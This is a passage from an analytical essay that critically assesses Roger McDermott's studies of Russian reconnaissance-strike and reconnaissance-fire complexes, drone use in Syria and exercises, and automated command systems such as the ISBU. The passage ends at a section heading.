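# Roger McDermott on Russian reconnaissance-strike and reconnaissance-fire complexes

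## McDermott's work and the Soviet origins of the two complexes

A reconnaissance-strike complex (RUK, in its Russian abbreviation) links the means of finding a target to a command centre and a long-range precision weapon, so that the weapon can hit the target soon after it is found. Soviet officers developed the idea late in the Cold War, together with a shorter-range counterpart for artillery, the reconnaissance-fire complex (ROK). Both are meant to save time, because a gun battery or missile launcher moves off shortly after firing, and coordinates that arrive late no longer show where it is. Russia has pursued both ever since, with long interruptions, and has used versions of them in Syria and Ukraine.

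Roger McDermott, an Oxford graduate who specialises in the armed forces of the former Soviet states, has followed that effort for well over a decade. By 2022 he was a senior fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, a research organisation in Washington, and a visiting fellow in war studies at King's College London. His *Russian Perspective on Network-Centric Warfare* (2011), written for the Foreign Military Studies Office, a US Army body that works from open sources, examined how Russian officers understood fighting with sensors, decision makers and weapons joined in one information network. His shorter articles, such as *Moscow Showcases Breakthrough in Automated Command and Control* in the Eurasia Daily Monitor, track Russian announcements as they are made. *The Russian Military Decision-Making Process & Automated Command and Control* (2020), written with Charles Bartles, a US Army officer and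 analyst, examines the work of headquarters and describes a tactical command system that took almost two decades to develop. McDermott's 2022 book, *Russia's Path to the High-Tech Battlespace*, collects seven long studies. His history of the vocabulary is in one of these, which the Jamestown Foundation also published separately as *Tracing Russia's Path to Network-Centric Military Capability*.

In the book's preface, McDermott says the work gives voice to the many Russians involved in reshaping their forces. This matters when citing him, because much of what he writes reports what Russian generals and military journals claim.

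### Two complexes, divided by depth

Grau and Bartles (2018), in *The Russian Reconnaissance Fire Complex Comes of Age*, define the reconnaissance-strike complex as long-range precision weapons linked to real-time intelligence through a centre that combines the intelligence and directs the fire. It uses surface-to-surface missiles and guided munitions from aircraft at operational depth, well behind the enemy's front. The reconnaissance-fire complex does the same job nearer the front with tactical artillery. Battalions and brigades normally run reconnaissance-fire missions, while army corps and larger formations run reconnaissance-strike missions.

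Kaushal and Cranny-Evans (2026) give distances for these levels in *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike*, written for the Royal United Services Institute in London. They take the distances from Michael Kofman and colleagues at the American research organisation CNA.

| Arrangement | Depth behind the enemy's front line | Main weapons | Command level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance-fire complex | Up to 40 km | Tube and rocket artillery, drones that dive on a target | Brigade, division |
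| Reconnaissance-strike complex | Up to 200 km | Multiple rocket launchers, aircraft | Corps, army |
| Reconnaissance-strike system | Up to 500 km or more | Iskander and similar missiles | The whole grouping of forces on a front |

Depth and weapon type are a guide to telling the two complexes apart, but there is no fixed border between them. Thomas (2020), in *Russian Electronic, Information, Navigation, and Reconnaissance-Strike and -Fire Operations*, cites a 2009 Russian article that gives nearly the same distances but places the Smerch, a heavy rocket launcher, in the short-range fire complex. In 2017 a Russian artillery colonel placed the Uragan, a lighter rocket launcher, in the strike complex. Bartles told Kaushal and Cranny-Evans that theorists had expected since the 1980s that the two complexes would merge as weapons improved. The war in Ukraine has since blurred the distinction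 further.

(Bartles wrote with Grau, wrote with McDermott, supplied the foreword to McDermott's book and gave Kaushal and Cranny-Evans an interview. When these works agree, that is weaker confirmation than it looks.)

### One pass through the loop

Russian officers call the whole sequence a *kontur*, which translates as "contour", "loop" or "circuit". The steps below combine a 2005 description by the Russian officer S. I. Matveyev, translated by Thomas, with Grau and Bartles's observations of Russian practice.

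1. A commander sets a fire task and sends reconnaissance to look for the target. The loop starts with a person giving an order.
2. A drone, radar or observer finds something, identifies it and measures its position. Grau and Bartles usually saw two people on a drone team, presumably one flying and the other working the sensors, and the team worked out the coordinates itself. Software could speed up both the recognition and the measuring.
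3. The coordinates travel to the command centre. Matveyev wanted this step automated. In practice, Grau and Bartles found, Russian drones had no direct link to the guns' fire control: the operators told observers in an artillery reconnaissance vehicle, who told the fire direction post. Every such handover costs time, and the portable Strelets-M system exists largely to shorten the relay.
4. The centre compares the report with information from other sources. Data processing has the most to offer here, since matching reports and calculating firing data are clerical work.
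5. Someone decides to strike. Matveyev's text, at least in translation, has a decision taken without naming who takes it. In the artillery units that Grau and Bartles describe, battery and battalion commanders stay forward, usually beside the infantry or tank commander they support, and call for fire from there. A staff officer back with the guns works out the firing solution. A computer can put the choice in front of an officer sooner, but the officer can still take as long as he likes over it.
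6. The weapon fires, the crew leaves before the enemy can answer, and reconnaissance checks the damage. If the target survives, the loop runs again.

Matveyev wanted the strike to land within three to seven minutes of detection, with at least an even chance of destroying the target. A later Russian writer, V. Litvinenko, broke down part of this cycle for a rocket artillery battalion. According to Thomas's account of his figures, the artillery chief needs 20 to 40 seconds to produce and send a report, the battalion's command needs another 17 to 28 seconds to coordinate with reconnaissance, and the crews need 30 to 60 seconds to lay and load. The staff work, which is the part automation can shorten, therefore takes slightly longer than the physical work.

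In 2017 Major General Vadim Marusin of the Ground Forces staff put the time from reconnaissance to engagement at "literally 10 seconds", a figure Grau and Bartles quote without comment. Litvinenko's loading time alone is longer than that. Perhaps Marusin meant only the time needed to pass data, or assumed the guns were already loaded and aimed. Russian units exercising in the southern Urals reported three to four minutes, which is far more plausible.

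### From Ogarkov to the reforms of 2008

The two complexes belong to a body of Soviet thought about a "revolution in military affairs". Soviet writers had discussed such a revolution since the 1960s, and at first they meant nuclear weapons. By the early 1980s, the General Staff under Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov meant fast data processing and communications applied to conventional firepower. Its immediate worry was US projects such as Assault Breaker, a plan for hitting armoured forces deep behind the front with guided weapons. Ogarkov acknowledged that such projects would change the character of combat if they worked as intended. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans summarise what Soviet theorists expected to follow: dispersed units with gaps between them, fighting mostly by battalions and regiments, artillery engagements at 30 to 40 km, and guided munitions replacing much of the massed barrage.

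It is less clear how much of this the Soviet Union built. Grau and Bartles write that it made good progress on both complexes before it collapsed. But according to the Russian *Military Encyclopedia* of 2003, in an entry translated by Thomas, the reconnaissance-fire complex never reached practical use because it suited only a few kinds of target, such as tank columns and guns that were firing. The encyclopedia does count a naval system of the mid-1950s, in which aircraft passed radar images to missile submarines, as an early reconnaissance-strike complex, though that label appears to have been applied later. A Soviet tactics textbook of 1987 described both complexes but attributed its assessment to foreign specialists, and Thomas could not tell whose equipment it was describing. The Soviet army probably had a worked-out concept and some of the parts, but no system in general service on land.

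Efforts to computerise command also struggled. In the 2011 paper McDermott describes Manevr ("manoeuvre"), a project begun in 1983 to bring artillery, missiles and aviation under one computerised command system. One of its designers, Robert Nikolayev, recalled that the army's communications directorate fought it and insisted its own unreliable equipment was perfect. In 1993 Nikolayev started on a successor for the airborne troops, which was largely ready by early 2000, but the forces never adopted it. Money was short throughout the 1990s, and Moscow relied on nuclear weapons to compensate for weak conventional forces. Theorists continued their work without the hardware. Major General Vladimir Slipchenko, for example, wrote of "sixth-generation" wars, which precision weapons would decide without contact between armies. McDermott notes in the Jamestown Foundation's *The Revolution in Russian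 Military Decision-Making* that Russian headquarters in the early 2000s could not pass orders digitally and still relied on paper.

In October 2008, after the war with Georgia that August, the defence minister, Anatoliy Serdyukov, announced a reform that replaced divisions with smaller brigades, removed layers of command and cut the officer corps. McDermott argues in the 2011 paper that the pursuit of network-centric warfare drove the whole programme, although the declared agenda never mentioned it. His evidence is circumstantial but not bad. The new brigades suited a networked force, and the army began testing automated command (software and communications that gather data, calculate and pass on orders) in its big exercises of 2009. But in the later Jamestown Foundation study, McDermott himself reports a remark that counts against this thesis. Vitaly Shlykov, often called the intellectual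 father of the reform, explained in 2010 that senior officers had no advanced grasp of the concept, but enough to "light a fire under" the defence industry. This suggests that network-centric warfare was at least partly a slogan for getting better equipment.

McDermott expected slower progress than the generals did. General Nikolai Makarov, then chief of the General Staff, promised network-centric command by 2015, while McDermott expected it to take ten to twenty years. The Kavkaz 2012 exercise supported his caution by exposing more than 200 defects in the prototype tactical command system. The General Staff recommended cancelling the contract, which survived only because the politician Dmitry Rogozin intervened.

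In a 2010 interview, Makarov also said that software would identify the best options, choose weapons and estimate the effect of an attack, but that the commanding officer "still has the final say". McDermott quotes the passage in both works and adds emphasis to those last words in the Jamestown Foundation study. He adds that the human component will remain important, but does not ask how much of a decision is left to an officer who chooses among options that software has prepared.

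### The names, and whether Russia copied the West

McDermott divides the Russian terms into three groups by date. RUK and ROK were the key terms "since the 1990s". In the early 2000s military scientists added the reconnaissance-strike system (RUS), the reconnaissance-fire system (ROS) and the reconnaissance-fire operation (ROO). By 2009 they had added the information-strike system (IUS) and the information-strike operation (IUO), which extend the idea to attacks on an enemy's command networks and data.

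McDermott has the order right, but his dates are too late. Besides the 1987 textbook, Thomas cites a discussion of reconnaissance-strike from 1984. He also found both ROS and ROO in a 1996 article by Colonel General Viktor Barynkin of the General Staff, and the information-strike operation in print by 2007. McDermott may have meant only that RUK and ROK dominated the post-Soviet debate from the 1990s, which would be compatible with a Soviet origin, and he does trace the thinking behind them to Ogarkov. But a reader who took his dates to mark the origin of the complexes would place them about a decade too late.

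McDermott picks ROS from these terms as the closest Russian equivalent of network-centric warfare, but he gives little argument for the choice. Russian has a literal translation, *setetsentricheskaia voina*, but Russian experts used it mainly for what the United States and NATO were doing. The case for ROS therefore has to rest on the definitions. A complex links particular sensors to particular weapons, while Matveyev defined the system as containing the complexes under a single automated command. That is recognisably the network of sensors, decision makers and weapons in the Western concept.

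The ROS corresponds only loosely to network-centric warfare, differing in scope and authority. ROS is mostly an artillery term. The 2003 encyclopedia reserved it for the rocket forces and artillery, and Grau and Bartles treat it as chiefly tactical, whereas network-centric warfare covers everything a force does. A collection that Russia's General Staff issued in 2010 described network-centric forces as organising themselves from below, "without waiting for orders from above". Barynkin, by contrast, wanted the parts of a ROS integrated "hierarchically", which suggests a form of networking that speeds up the chain of command without replacing it. In 2011 McDermott expected a greater change, writing that the new principles would displace the rigid vertical system. In the Jamestown Foundation study, he lists the absence of delegated authority among the remaining obstacles.

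That difference in military culture is also McDermott's main reason for rejecting the idea that Russia simply copied the West. He argues that American and NATO methods were unlikely to fit the Russian system, and that Russian theorists had their own tradition to draw on. They also studied foreign failures, including Sweden's abandoned attempt at network-centric warfare. He is right that the lineage is Soviet, but selective borrowing in response to a threat fits the record better than either copying or independent invention. Ogarkov was reacting to American programmes, and Aleksandr Kondratyev of military intelligence, whom McDermott treats as the leading Russian authority, made his name by writing about the US armed forces.

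The most eminent Russian critic of this whole direction was General Makhmut Gareev, president of the Academy of Military Sciences until his death in 2019. According to the Jamestown Foundation study, he argued against adopting network-centric warfare at all. The 2011 paper gives his reasons and makes him sound less absolute. He argued that Russia would still need ground troops because it had enormous territory to defend and threats on every side. Afghanistan and Chechnya had shown how badly planners underestimated urban fighting, and precision weapons might achieve little "if opposed skillfully". In 2009 he pointed out that old-fashioned contact warfare had largely achieved Moscow's aims in Georgia, where a campaign of distant strikes would have been difficult and politically risky. He accepted that Russia should acquire the new capabilities, but he wanted it to keep the means of close combat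 and be ready to force such fighting on an enemy who hoped to avoid it.

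## Drones and digital targeting in Syria and in exercises, 2015 to 2021

Russia began its air campaign in Syria on 30 September 2015, in support of Bashar al-Assad's government, and the General Staff used it to try out long-range precision strikes on an enemy with no air force and few air defences. On 7 October, four ships in the Caspian Sea fired 26 Kalibr cruise missiles at targets in Syria. Russia had never used such weapons in combat. McDermott (2021), in *Russia’s Entry to Sixth-Generation Warfare*, counts the navy's later strikes: 18 missiles in November, four in December, and never more than ten at a time after that. He interprets the smaller salvoes as a sign of growing confidence. The navy may also have run short of targets that justified a cruise missile, and he gives no hit rates that would show which explanation is right.

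These launches are weak evidence of how fast a reconnaissance-strike complex could work, because depots and command posts don't move. McDermott calls the missiles an expensive choice against stationary targets and says Russian cruise missiles still struggled to hit moving ones. A strike in Hama province in June 2017 came closest to a full reconnaissance-strike loop. Russian forces watched the escape routes from Raqqa day and night, identified places where Islamic State fighters had set up command posts and stored ammunition, and fired six Kalibrs at them from two frigates and a submarine. Bombers then attacked what was left. This account comes from the Russian defence ministry, and even by that account the fighters had time to set up these sites before the strike.

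General Valery Gerasimov, chief of the General Staff, said in 2018 that new software and command arrangements had cut the preparation time for long-range precision weapons "by one and a half times". He presumably meant by a third, but McDermott does not quote the original preparation time.

### Mostly unguided bombs

McDermott writes in the Jamestown Foundation study that Russian forces in Syria relied remarkably little on massed artillery, made more use of precision strikes and immediately sent drones to check the damage. He cites a 2016 article in the General Staff's journal in which O. V. Tikhanchev described reconnaissance-strike complexes that combined aircraft with ship-launched missiles. But most operations still used unguided weapons, and the networked experiments were "a small fraction" of the total.

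In October 2015, McDermott relayed an anonymous source's claim that Su-34 bomber crews could pass target coordinates to each other without going through a command centre on the ground. In the same article, *Russia Tests Network-Centric Air Operations in Syria*, published in the Eurasia Daily Monitor, he pointed out that most sorties dropped "dumb" munitions, mostly from high altitude.

In autumn 2018, McDermott gave a more favourable account in *Russia's Network-Centric Warfare Capability*, published in the Eurasia Daily Monitor. He wrote that satellites, drones and individual soldiers in Syria had sent live observations to the National Defence Management Centre in Moscow, and that the system had worked well. Nearly all the detail comes from one article in *Zvezda Weekly*, a magazine from the defence ministry's media group, so his caveats of 2015, 2020 and 2021 deserve more weight.

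Russia found a cheap way to make its unguided bombs more accurate. The SVP-24, a computer aboard the aircraft, compares the aircraft's position with the target's coordinates, allows for wind, speed and the bomb's trajectory, and releases the bomb at the calculated moment. Some Russian sources claimed accuracy of four to seven metres from a height of five or six kilometres. The military analyst Oleg Falichev put it at 15 to 20 metres in combat, compared with 50 to 100 metres without the system. Michael Kofman of CNA thought the gain was limited because the danger from shoulder-fired missiles kept aircraft above 4,000 metres.

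McDermott leans towards the Russian view, though he accepts that the result fell short of a guided weapon. He reports that crews used the SVP-24 on over half of more than 18,000 sorties by August 2018. The same study quotes a ministry total of 34,000 sorties by the end of 2017, so the smaller number must cover only part of the flying. The computer matters here because it depends on someone else's reconnaissance. If a scout or drone measures the target's position wrongly, the bomb will miss even if the SVP-24 works correctly.

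Russia used drones heavily in Syria, but the figures for how heavily conflict. McDermott (2022), in *Russia’s UAVs and UCAVs*, quotes the Israeli scholar Dmitry Adamsky's estimate that 60 to 70 were flying over the theatre at any given moment. The American Foreign Policy Council's *The Rise of Russia’s Hi-Tech Military* gives the Russian defence ministry's total as 140,000 flying hours in at least 23,000 sorties. Spread over three years, that averages about five drones in the air at a time. Adamsky's figure makes more sense as the number of drones deployed than as the number in the air.

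### From scout to drone at Zapad 2021

The American Foreign Policy Council notes that Russia went into Syria without the ability to hit targets quickly after identifying them. One remedy was to bypass headquarters, as in an exercise at the Pogonovo training ground near Voronezh in February 2018. Tanks moved out of cover, fired and moved again. When the mock enemy's artillery opened fire, Orlan-10 drones and radars located the guns and sent their positions directly to the Russian gun crews. Major General Timur Trubienko, deputy commander of the Ground Forces, said the information bypassed headquarters to save time.

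In *Russia's Armed Forces Rehearse New 'Shock-Fire' Tactics*, published in the Eurasia Daily Monitor, McDermott doubted the ministry's claim that these tactics were new, since Russian forces had already fought in much this way in eastern Ukraine. He thought the ministry had instead become more willing to talk about them. One drawback of bypassing headquarters is that nobody there can check the report before the guns fire. McDermott does not say who at the guns gave the order.

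During Zapad 2021, a joint Russian-Belarusian exercise held from 10 to 16 September, the command post still received targeting data. It did so through the portable Strelets-M system, which can take in data from rangefinders, thermal imagers, radars and small drones. McDermott describes the sequence in *Russia’s Armed Forces Enhance UAV Strike Capability* (2021), in the Eurasia Daily Monitor. A reconnaissance officer with a motorised rifle or tank unit finds a target and measures its position with a rangefinder. Strelets-M sends the coordinates to the command post and the drone operators in real time. A Forpost or an Inokhodets, two of Russia's larger drones, then attacks with guided missiles. Lighter drones scouted for the Inokhodets during the advance.

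The Moscow military commentator Viktor Murakhovsky explained that reconnaissance before an attack finds the important targets, but reinforcements or a well-camouflaged strongpoint may appear only once the attack is under way. The arrangement was meant to destroy these before they stopped the attack. The ministry said this was the first time the two drones had supported attacking troops, according to TASS's *Strike drones, Terminator tank support vehicles assist in offensive at Zapad-2021 drill* (2021).

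McDermott gives two performance figures, both from the Russian press and neither from an independent test. *Izvestia* reported that strikes from a height of four kilometres were accurate to about ten metres. *Nezavisimoye Voyennoye Obozreniye*, a Moscow military weekly, reported that Strelets-M runs for up to 12 hours on one charge, so how long a patrol can work depends on how many spare batteries it can carry. The accuracy figure also depends on the drone and its weapon, since Strelets-M supplies only the point to aim at. A ten-metre miss is acceptable for a large bomb, but the Forpost also carried a 20-kilogram bomb, which a tank might well survive at that distance.

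Most of the time Strelets-M saves is in the relay that Grau and Bartles described. The command post and the drone operators receive the same coordinates at the same time, nobody has to copy them out, and an operator can turn the drone towards the target while an officer is still considering it. It cannot shorten the drone's flight or the time the operator needs to pick out the target on a screen.

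People seem to make the remaining choices. A scout decides that the shape in the rangefinder is an enemy vehicle worth reporting. An officer weighs it against other targets, and an operator finds it again and releases the weapon. This is an inference from the equipment, because McDermott describes how data moves but says almost nothing about who has the authority to decide. He does not say whether the operator had to wait for the command post's approval. The *Zvezda Weekly* article that he relayed in 2018 lists "recognition of targets" among the tasks of Strelets but does not explain whether software recognises the targets or only helps the scout to do so.

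### What the drones were for

Russian drones took on strike missions late. In McDermott's 2022 study, their main job is to find targets for the artillery, supply coordinates and correct the fire. They also assess damage and relay data. Some carry jammers, such as the Orlan-10s in the Leer-3 system, which could block mobile phones and send messages to the enemy. Missile brigades used drones to choose and guard launch positions for the Iskander.

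By then the army had made drones part of its ordinary structure. Each motorised rifle or tank brigade had a drone company of two platoons, one flying the Orlan-10 and similar aircraft and the other shorter-range types. Lieutenant General Mikhail Matveevskiy, head of the missile and artillery troops, told *Izvestia* in November 2021 that every artillery formation had drones. He said that including them in reconnaissance-strike and reconnaissance-fire complexes let his forces hit targets "in a time mode close to real time", but gave no figure in seconds or minutes. McDermott treats the statement as confirmation of how central drones had become. It is good evidence of what the artillery wanted drones for, but weaker evidence of how fast an ordinary battery could fire.

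Russia's drone fleet grew from about 500 in February 2014, according to Defence Minister Sergei Shoigu, to apparently 1,800 by 2018. In November 2021 President Vladimir Putin said it exceeded 2,000. On McDermott's own figures, the fleet more than tripled in four years and then grew much more slowly, though he calls the growth since 2008 "exponential". The totals also count every drone equally, whether it is a small hand-launched aircraft or a half-ton Forpost.

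McDermott expected reconnaissance to remain drones' main role, partly because, as he writes in the Jamestown Foundation study, Russia had never lacked firepower but had trouble finding targets. A cheap drone that corrects fire makes an existing battery more useful, whereas an armed drone adds a few small bombs. Strike drones were also slow to arrive. Russian industry had difficulty with engines, and the most prominent project, the heavy S-70 Okhotnik, was still in testing, with deliveries due in 2024. The British organisation Conflict Armament Research had examined six Russian military drones recovered by Ukrainian forces and found foreign parts in all of them.

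McDermott argues that Russia's strike drone programmes predated the 2020 war in Nagorno-Karabakh, where Azerbaijan used strike drones to devastating effect against Armenian forces with Soviet and Russian air defences. He found no evidence that the General Staff had sped up the programmes because of the war. The exercises of September 2021 give him some support. Russia tried out armed drones at Zapad, but units training with Strelets-M in the Eastern and Southern military districts used their drones only for reconnaissance and used artillery and helicopters for strikes.

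### The drone group that "fought autonomously"

Two years earlier, the Russian forces had tried a more ambitious use of drones at the Tsentr 2019 exercise, which also tested the ISBU combat information system for headquarters. Unnamed defence ministry sources told *Izvestia* that a group of drones had searched for and attacked headquarters, communications centres and air defences in the mock enemy's rear. In *Moscow Places Growing Priority on UAV Strike Groups* (2019) in the Eurasia Daily Monitor, McDermott repeats the claim that the group "fought autonomously", explaining that it did so without resorting to other weapons systems. The phrase therefore means that the group did not call in artillery or aircraft, and it does not establish that the drones had no operators.

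Defense One's *Russia Says It Used Autonomous Armed Strike Drones in a Wargame* (2019) described small drones that found and bombed targets "with minimal human guidance", but noted that some observers had questions about the claim. The War Zone's *Russian Drone “Strike Groups” Jammed And Bombed Air Defenses During Huge Exercise* (2019) described armed Orlan-10s working with others that carried sensors and jamming equipment.

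McDermott describes how Orlan-10s work in a group. One drone scouts at an altitude of 1 to 1.5 kilometres, a second jams communications on the ground, and a third relays information to the base from about 4.5 to 5 kilometres. The relay suggests that somebody at the base was watching, which makes it more likely that human operators were involved. It does not show who released the bombs, or whether software had already picked out the target.

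Other Russian writers also described machine-run groups as a future development. In an article that McDermott cites, V. P. Kutakhov and A. E. Titov saw reliance on human operators as a limit on what drones could do, and expected groups with "intelligent group management" in the near future. In *The Rise of Russia's Military Robots* (2021), a report that McDermott co-wrote, Allik, Fahey and colleagues found that Russian planners had not specified how much autonomy they wanted. They expected it to develop gradually and to differ between functions, so a drone might navigate by itself long before it chose what to attack.

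McDermott's conclusion makes this less clear because he writes of "autonomous strike groups acting independently" without repeating his definition. He also calls the test an experiment with heavy strike drones, although the armed aircraft he describes is the Orlan-10, which according to Defense One weighs 15 kilograms and carries about six kilograms. Lieutenant General Valery Gorbenko, a former air force and air defence commander quoted in McDermott's article, was more restrained. He said that even a weakly armed drone could destroy expensive equipment, but that so far drones were more dangerous as scouts and fire spotters.

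### Agamalyan's four weaknesses

The best corrective to the official claims in McDermott's work comes from a drone manufacturer. V. A. Agamalyan, general director of the Moscow company YuVS Avia, co-wrote a paper for a 2017 conference on what reduced the effectiveness of small drones, drawing on tests and real use by the defence and emergencies ministries. McDermott takes four weaknesses from it:

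1. Different makers' drones did not work together. Cameras, radios, control stations, batteries and software were all incompatible, even between products that did the same job.
2. An enemy could jam or take over the control channel, interrupt the data coming back and block satellite navigation.
3. Drones had no place in the automated command systems. Developers were busy building software to plan operations and direct troops and weapons, but it did not include drones in its control loops.
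4. Units planned the use of each drone separately, so commanders could not shift drones to where they needed them or concentrate them.

The third weakness most undermines the idea of a reconnaissance-fire complex. It also makes the fourth harder to fix, because a commander can hardly redistribute available drones that his system does not show. Agamalyan and his co-authors wanted drone control stations to use the command system's software and data formats, and they wanted the necessary equipment installed in command posts.

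Their paper is hard to reconcile with the *Zvezda Weekly* article published a year later, which said that Strelets could exchange data with all Russian reconnaissance systems, including drones. McDermott reports both accounts without comparing them. Agamalyan's is more believable because he is specific and describes faults in his own industry's products, although a manufacturer might also hope to win work by fixing them.

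Some of this may have improved by 2021. At Zapad, Strelets-M sent coordinates from a scout to a drone operator, but this linked two people and did not bring the drones themselves into an automated command system. McDermott still described the problems as "present and persistent" in 2022. If he was right, people kept relaying information between drones and command posts at least partly because the software could not, so their presence is poor evidence that Russian commanders had decided a person ought to be there.

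## Automated headquarters and the commander's decision, 2018 to 2021

Drones and portable terminals speed up the search for a target, but a headquarters still has to decide where to send its guns and troops. By spring 2018 McDermott thought Russia was making real progress on this too. In Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Russia’s Armed Forces Strive for Command-and-Control Superiority in the Modern Battlespace*, he described theorists who expected the contest for information on the battlefield to become a contest for superiority in command and control (C2), in which Russia would use strikes and jamming against the enemy's sensors, communications and headquarters. He judged the gap between such theory and Russian practice to be "clearly narrowing".

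McDermott's evidence was indirect. When the United States, Britain and France attacked Syrian chemical weapons sites in April 2018, they took care to avoid Russian forces, and he read this as a sign of Russian advances in networked command. But the three governments would have avoided a clash with a nuclear power even without such advances. He reported something more definite in November 2019.

### How the ISBU prepares a decision

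The Russian defence ministry had announced a breakthrough in automated C2, and McDermott described it in Eurasia Daily Monitor a week after *Izvestia* broke the story. Russian regulations require a commander to weigh a long list of factors before committing troops. Staff officers used to collect the figures from subordinate units and add them up almost by hand. The ISBU combat information system takes over most of that work:

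1. It gathers data on the commander's own forces, the enemy, roads, weather, ammunition, fuel and even morale, all expressed as numbers.
2. Its algorithms turn the numbers into possible plans. A plan covers how much force to send in which direction, how much ammunition to fire, where to place reserves, and how to move supplies and evacuate the wounded.
3. It ranks the plans, with the likeliest to succeed at the top. The commander can tell it what to put first, such as the time a mission will take, the forecast losses or the resources it will consume.
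4. The commander chooses a plan.

The calculation reportedly takes seconds. Viktor Murakhovsky, a military commentator, told *Izvestia* that the software also used artificial intelligence to estimate the chances of taking particular areas and lines. He gave no details of the method and said the software's main task was to automate calculations that headquarters already made. He said the system's accuracy depended on its source data and its algorithms, which developers were still improving.

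The ISBU plans battles, while directing a reconnaissance-fire complex requires someone to decide within minutes whether to hit a particular gun. The ISBU affects targeting earlier, at the planning stage, because a plan that assigns ammunition and a main direction of attack also determines which targets will matter.

The software needs networks to supply data and carry the resulting orders. McDermott calls Akatsia-M an important element of the breakthrough, and the ministry had set aside more than 21 billion roubles (about $330 million) to buy it. The table draws on his article and his 2020 study with Bartles.

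| System | Where the forces use it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| YeSU-TZ | Ground Forces divisions and brigades, down to the squad | Collects reports, shows both sides' troops on an electronic map, sends orders |
| Andromeda-D | Airborne Forces | Does the same for paratroopers |
| Akatsia-M | Headquarters of armies and army corps | Shows the wider situation, exchanges data with the other services and with the National Defence Management Centre in Moscow |
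| ISBU | Any level, according to Murakhovsky | Calculates and ranks plans |

In principle, a platoon leader's tablet reports losses through YeSU-TZ, Akatsia-M adds them to the picture at army headquarters, and the ISBU recalculates what the army can attempt. Targeting systems such as Strelets are separate. McDermott and Bartles note that the two kinds of system reportedly communicate, but that nobody has disclosed how closely they are integrated.

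### The claim that Russia had overtaken NATO

McDermott concluded that the ISBU put Russian decision-making and automated command and control "beyond the existing capabilities" of NATO's armed forces. He wrote that NATO planners would have to adjust to this "new reality".

That is a large conclusion to draw from one exercise and a handful of Russian press reports. At Tsentr 2019 the forces tested Akatsia-M, Andromeda and YeSU-TZ together, and part of the test concerned protection against viruses. His article gives no planning times with and without the software, no assessment of whether the top-ranked plan was good, and no comparison with a NATO headquarters doing the same task. Besides Murakhovsky, its main named source is Denis Kuskov, the head of a telecommunications consultancy, who spoke mostly about what such technology would do in future. The evidence shows that the ministry had software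 worth testing in a large exercise.

McDermott's 2021 study for the Jamestown Foundation, *The Revolution in Russian Military Decision-Making*, gives figures from Sozvezdiye, the Voronezh company that leads work on YeSU-TZ. Sozvezdiye says the system cuts the time needed to command troops to a third. Collecting data and putting it on the map should take no more than 10 minutes, and giving subordinates their tasks no more than five. These are the developer's figures for its own product. It compares them with Russian standards for work without automation, so even if they are accurate, they don't show whether a Russian brigade plans faster than an American one.

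The obstacles that McDermott describes elsewhere weaken the claim further. In *Tracing Russia's Path to Network-Centric Military Capability*, also for the Jamestown Foundation, he sets the lack of delegated authority beside other obstacles: poor integration of forces, problems in designing and producing automated command systems, and little individual initiative at tactical levels. His study with Bartles shows what the technical problems meant in practice:

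- In trials in 2010, officers found the displays on YeSU-TZ devices too detailed to use easily, and there was public concern about whether the system would survive in combat.
- Of the more than 200 faults recorded at Kavkaz 2012, the testers put 160 down to human error. That made training as urgent as engineering.
- Equipping a single brigade cost an estimated 8 billion roubles ($123 million), and industry could supply only three brigades a year.
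- The Ground Forces, airborne troops, naval infantry and aerospace forces all had different systems, and new families of armoured vehicle were due to bring their own.

Making systems work together is central to automated command, and the Russian experts McDermott cites thought NATO was ahead in this. In 2017 the Russian specialists A. Ya. Oleynikov and I. I. Chusov pointed out that NATO had a single document setting standards for it, while Russia had none. They warned that Russian forces could lose command and control in a networked war as a result.

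Russia had made progress since 2012. The ministry judged the trials at Kavkaz 2016 a success, and all fixed command posts were digital by then. But McDermott and Bartles wrote in 2020 that only part of the force had automated command equipment, and they expected adequate integration between 2025 and 2030. That timetable is hard to reconcile with a Russian lead in 2019. They also declined to call either side's way of making decisions "better", which is more defensible than the position McDermott had taken alone a year earlier.

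### Two ways of planning a battle

McDermott and Bartles also make a narrower, more plausible claim that Russian planning may gain more from computers than American planning does. They base it on the different roles of the commander and the staff.

An American commander gives the staff general guidance. The staff studies the situation and develops several alternative plans, and the commander approves one. A Russian commander is expected to devise the plan himself, usually by choosing from well-rehearsed battle drills and adjusting them to the terrain and the enemy. He often draws the plan on a map. His smaller staff checks the force ratios, requests supplies and turns his decision into orders. A strong American staff can make up for a weak commander by offering him several workable plans, but a Russian staff has much less chance to do so.

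The US Army divides its decision-making process into seven steps: receiving the mission, analysing it, developing courses of action, analysing them, comparing them, approving one and producing the orders. In the 2019 article McDermott says the Russian process has fewer steps but does not say how many. Any count would be somewhat artificial, because his studies describe the process as "shortened, but largely informal". That description comes from Western officers who worked alongside Russians on peacekeeping missions in the Balkans, well before Russia had these automated systems.

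Standard drills suit a computer because they limit the number of plans it has to consider. The calculations were largely standard too. Russian staffs have long used nomograms, printed charts with several scales. An officer lays a straight line across two known values, such as a column's length and speed, and reads off a third, such as the time the column needs to pass a point. Other nomograms give the number of shells needed to destroy a given share of a target, or the number of lorry trips needed to move a load.

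The most important calculation is the "correlation of forces and means". It starts with the number and quality of each side's weapons, then adjusts for training, terrain, morale, experience and whether a force is attacking or defending. It produces a probability of success and an expected rate of advance, which can determine which plan the commander adopts. Russian specialists have computerised both the charts and this calculation. McDermott and Bartles compare the whole process to a flow chart in which the staff fills in the variables. They expect automation to help NATO less because NATO planning relies more on estimates that people write.

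They report some evidence of time savings. A brigade's operations section needed three hours to plan supply and maintenance for a typical battle, which used to take up to a day. The Russians aimed to produce a whole battle plan in under six hours, compared with the eight hours they estimated the most advanced foreign armies needed.

McDermott and Bartles write that Russian commanders tend to begin planning only when they are confident they have all the information they need, whereas American and NATO commanders start as the information comes in. This delay could cancel out much of the time saved by automation. It would be especially harmful against an enemy who jammed Russian communications, because the information might never be complete. McDermott and Bartles found no sign that Russian forces practised for this in large exercises.

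Limited delegation makes the problem worse. According to McDermott and Bartles, junior Russian commanders have little or no concept of "commander's intent", the NATO practice of telling subordinates what an operation is meant to achieve so that they can adapt the plan if the situation changes or communications fail. Faster software at headquarters does not help a company commander who has lost contact and has no authority to improvise. McDermott acknowledges that networked warfare increases the need for officers who can decide quickly and delegate, which is unfamiliar in the Russian system.

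### Who holds the "trigger"

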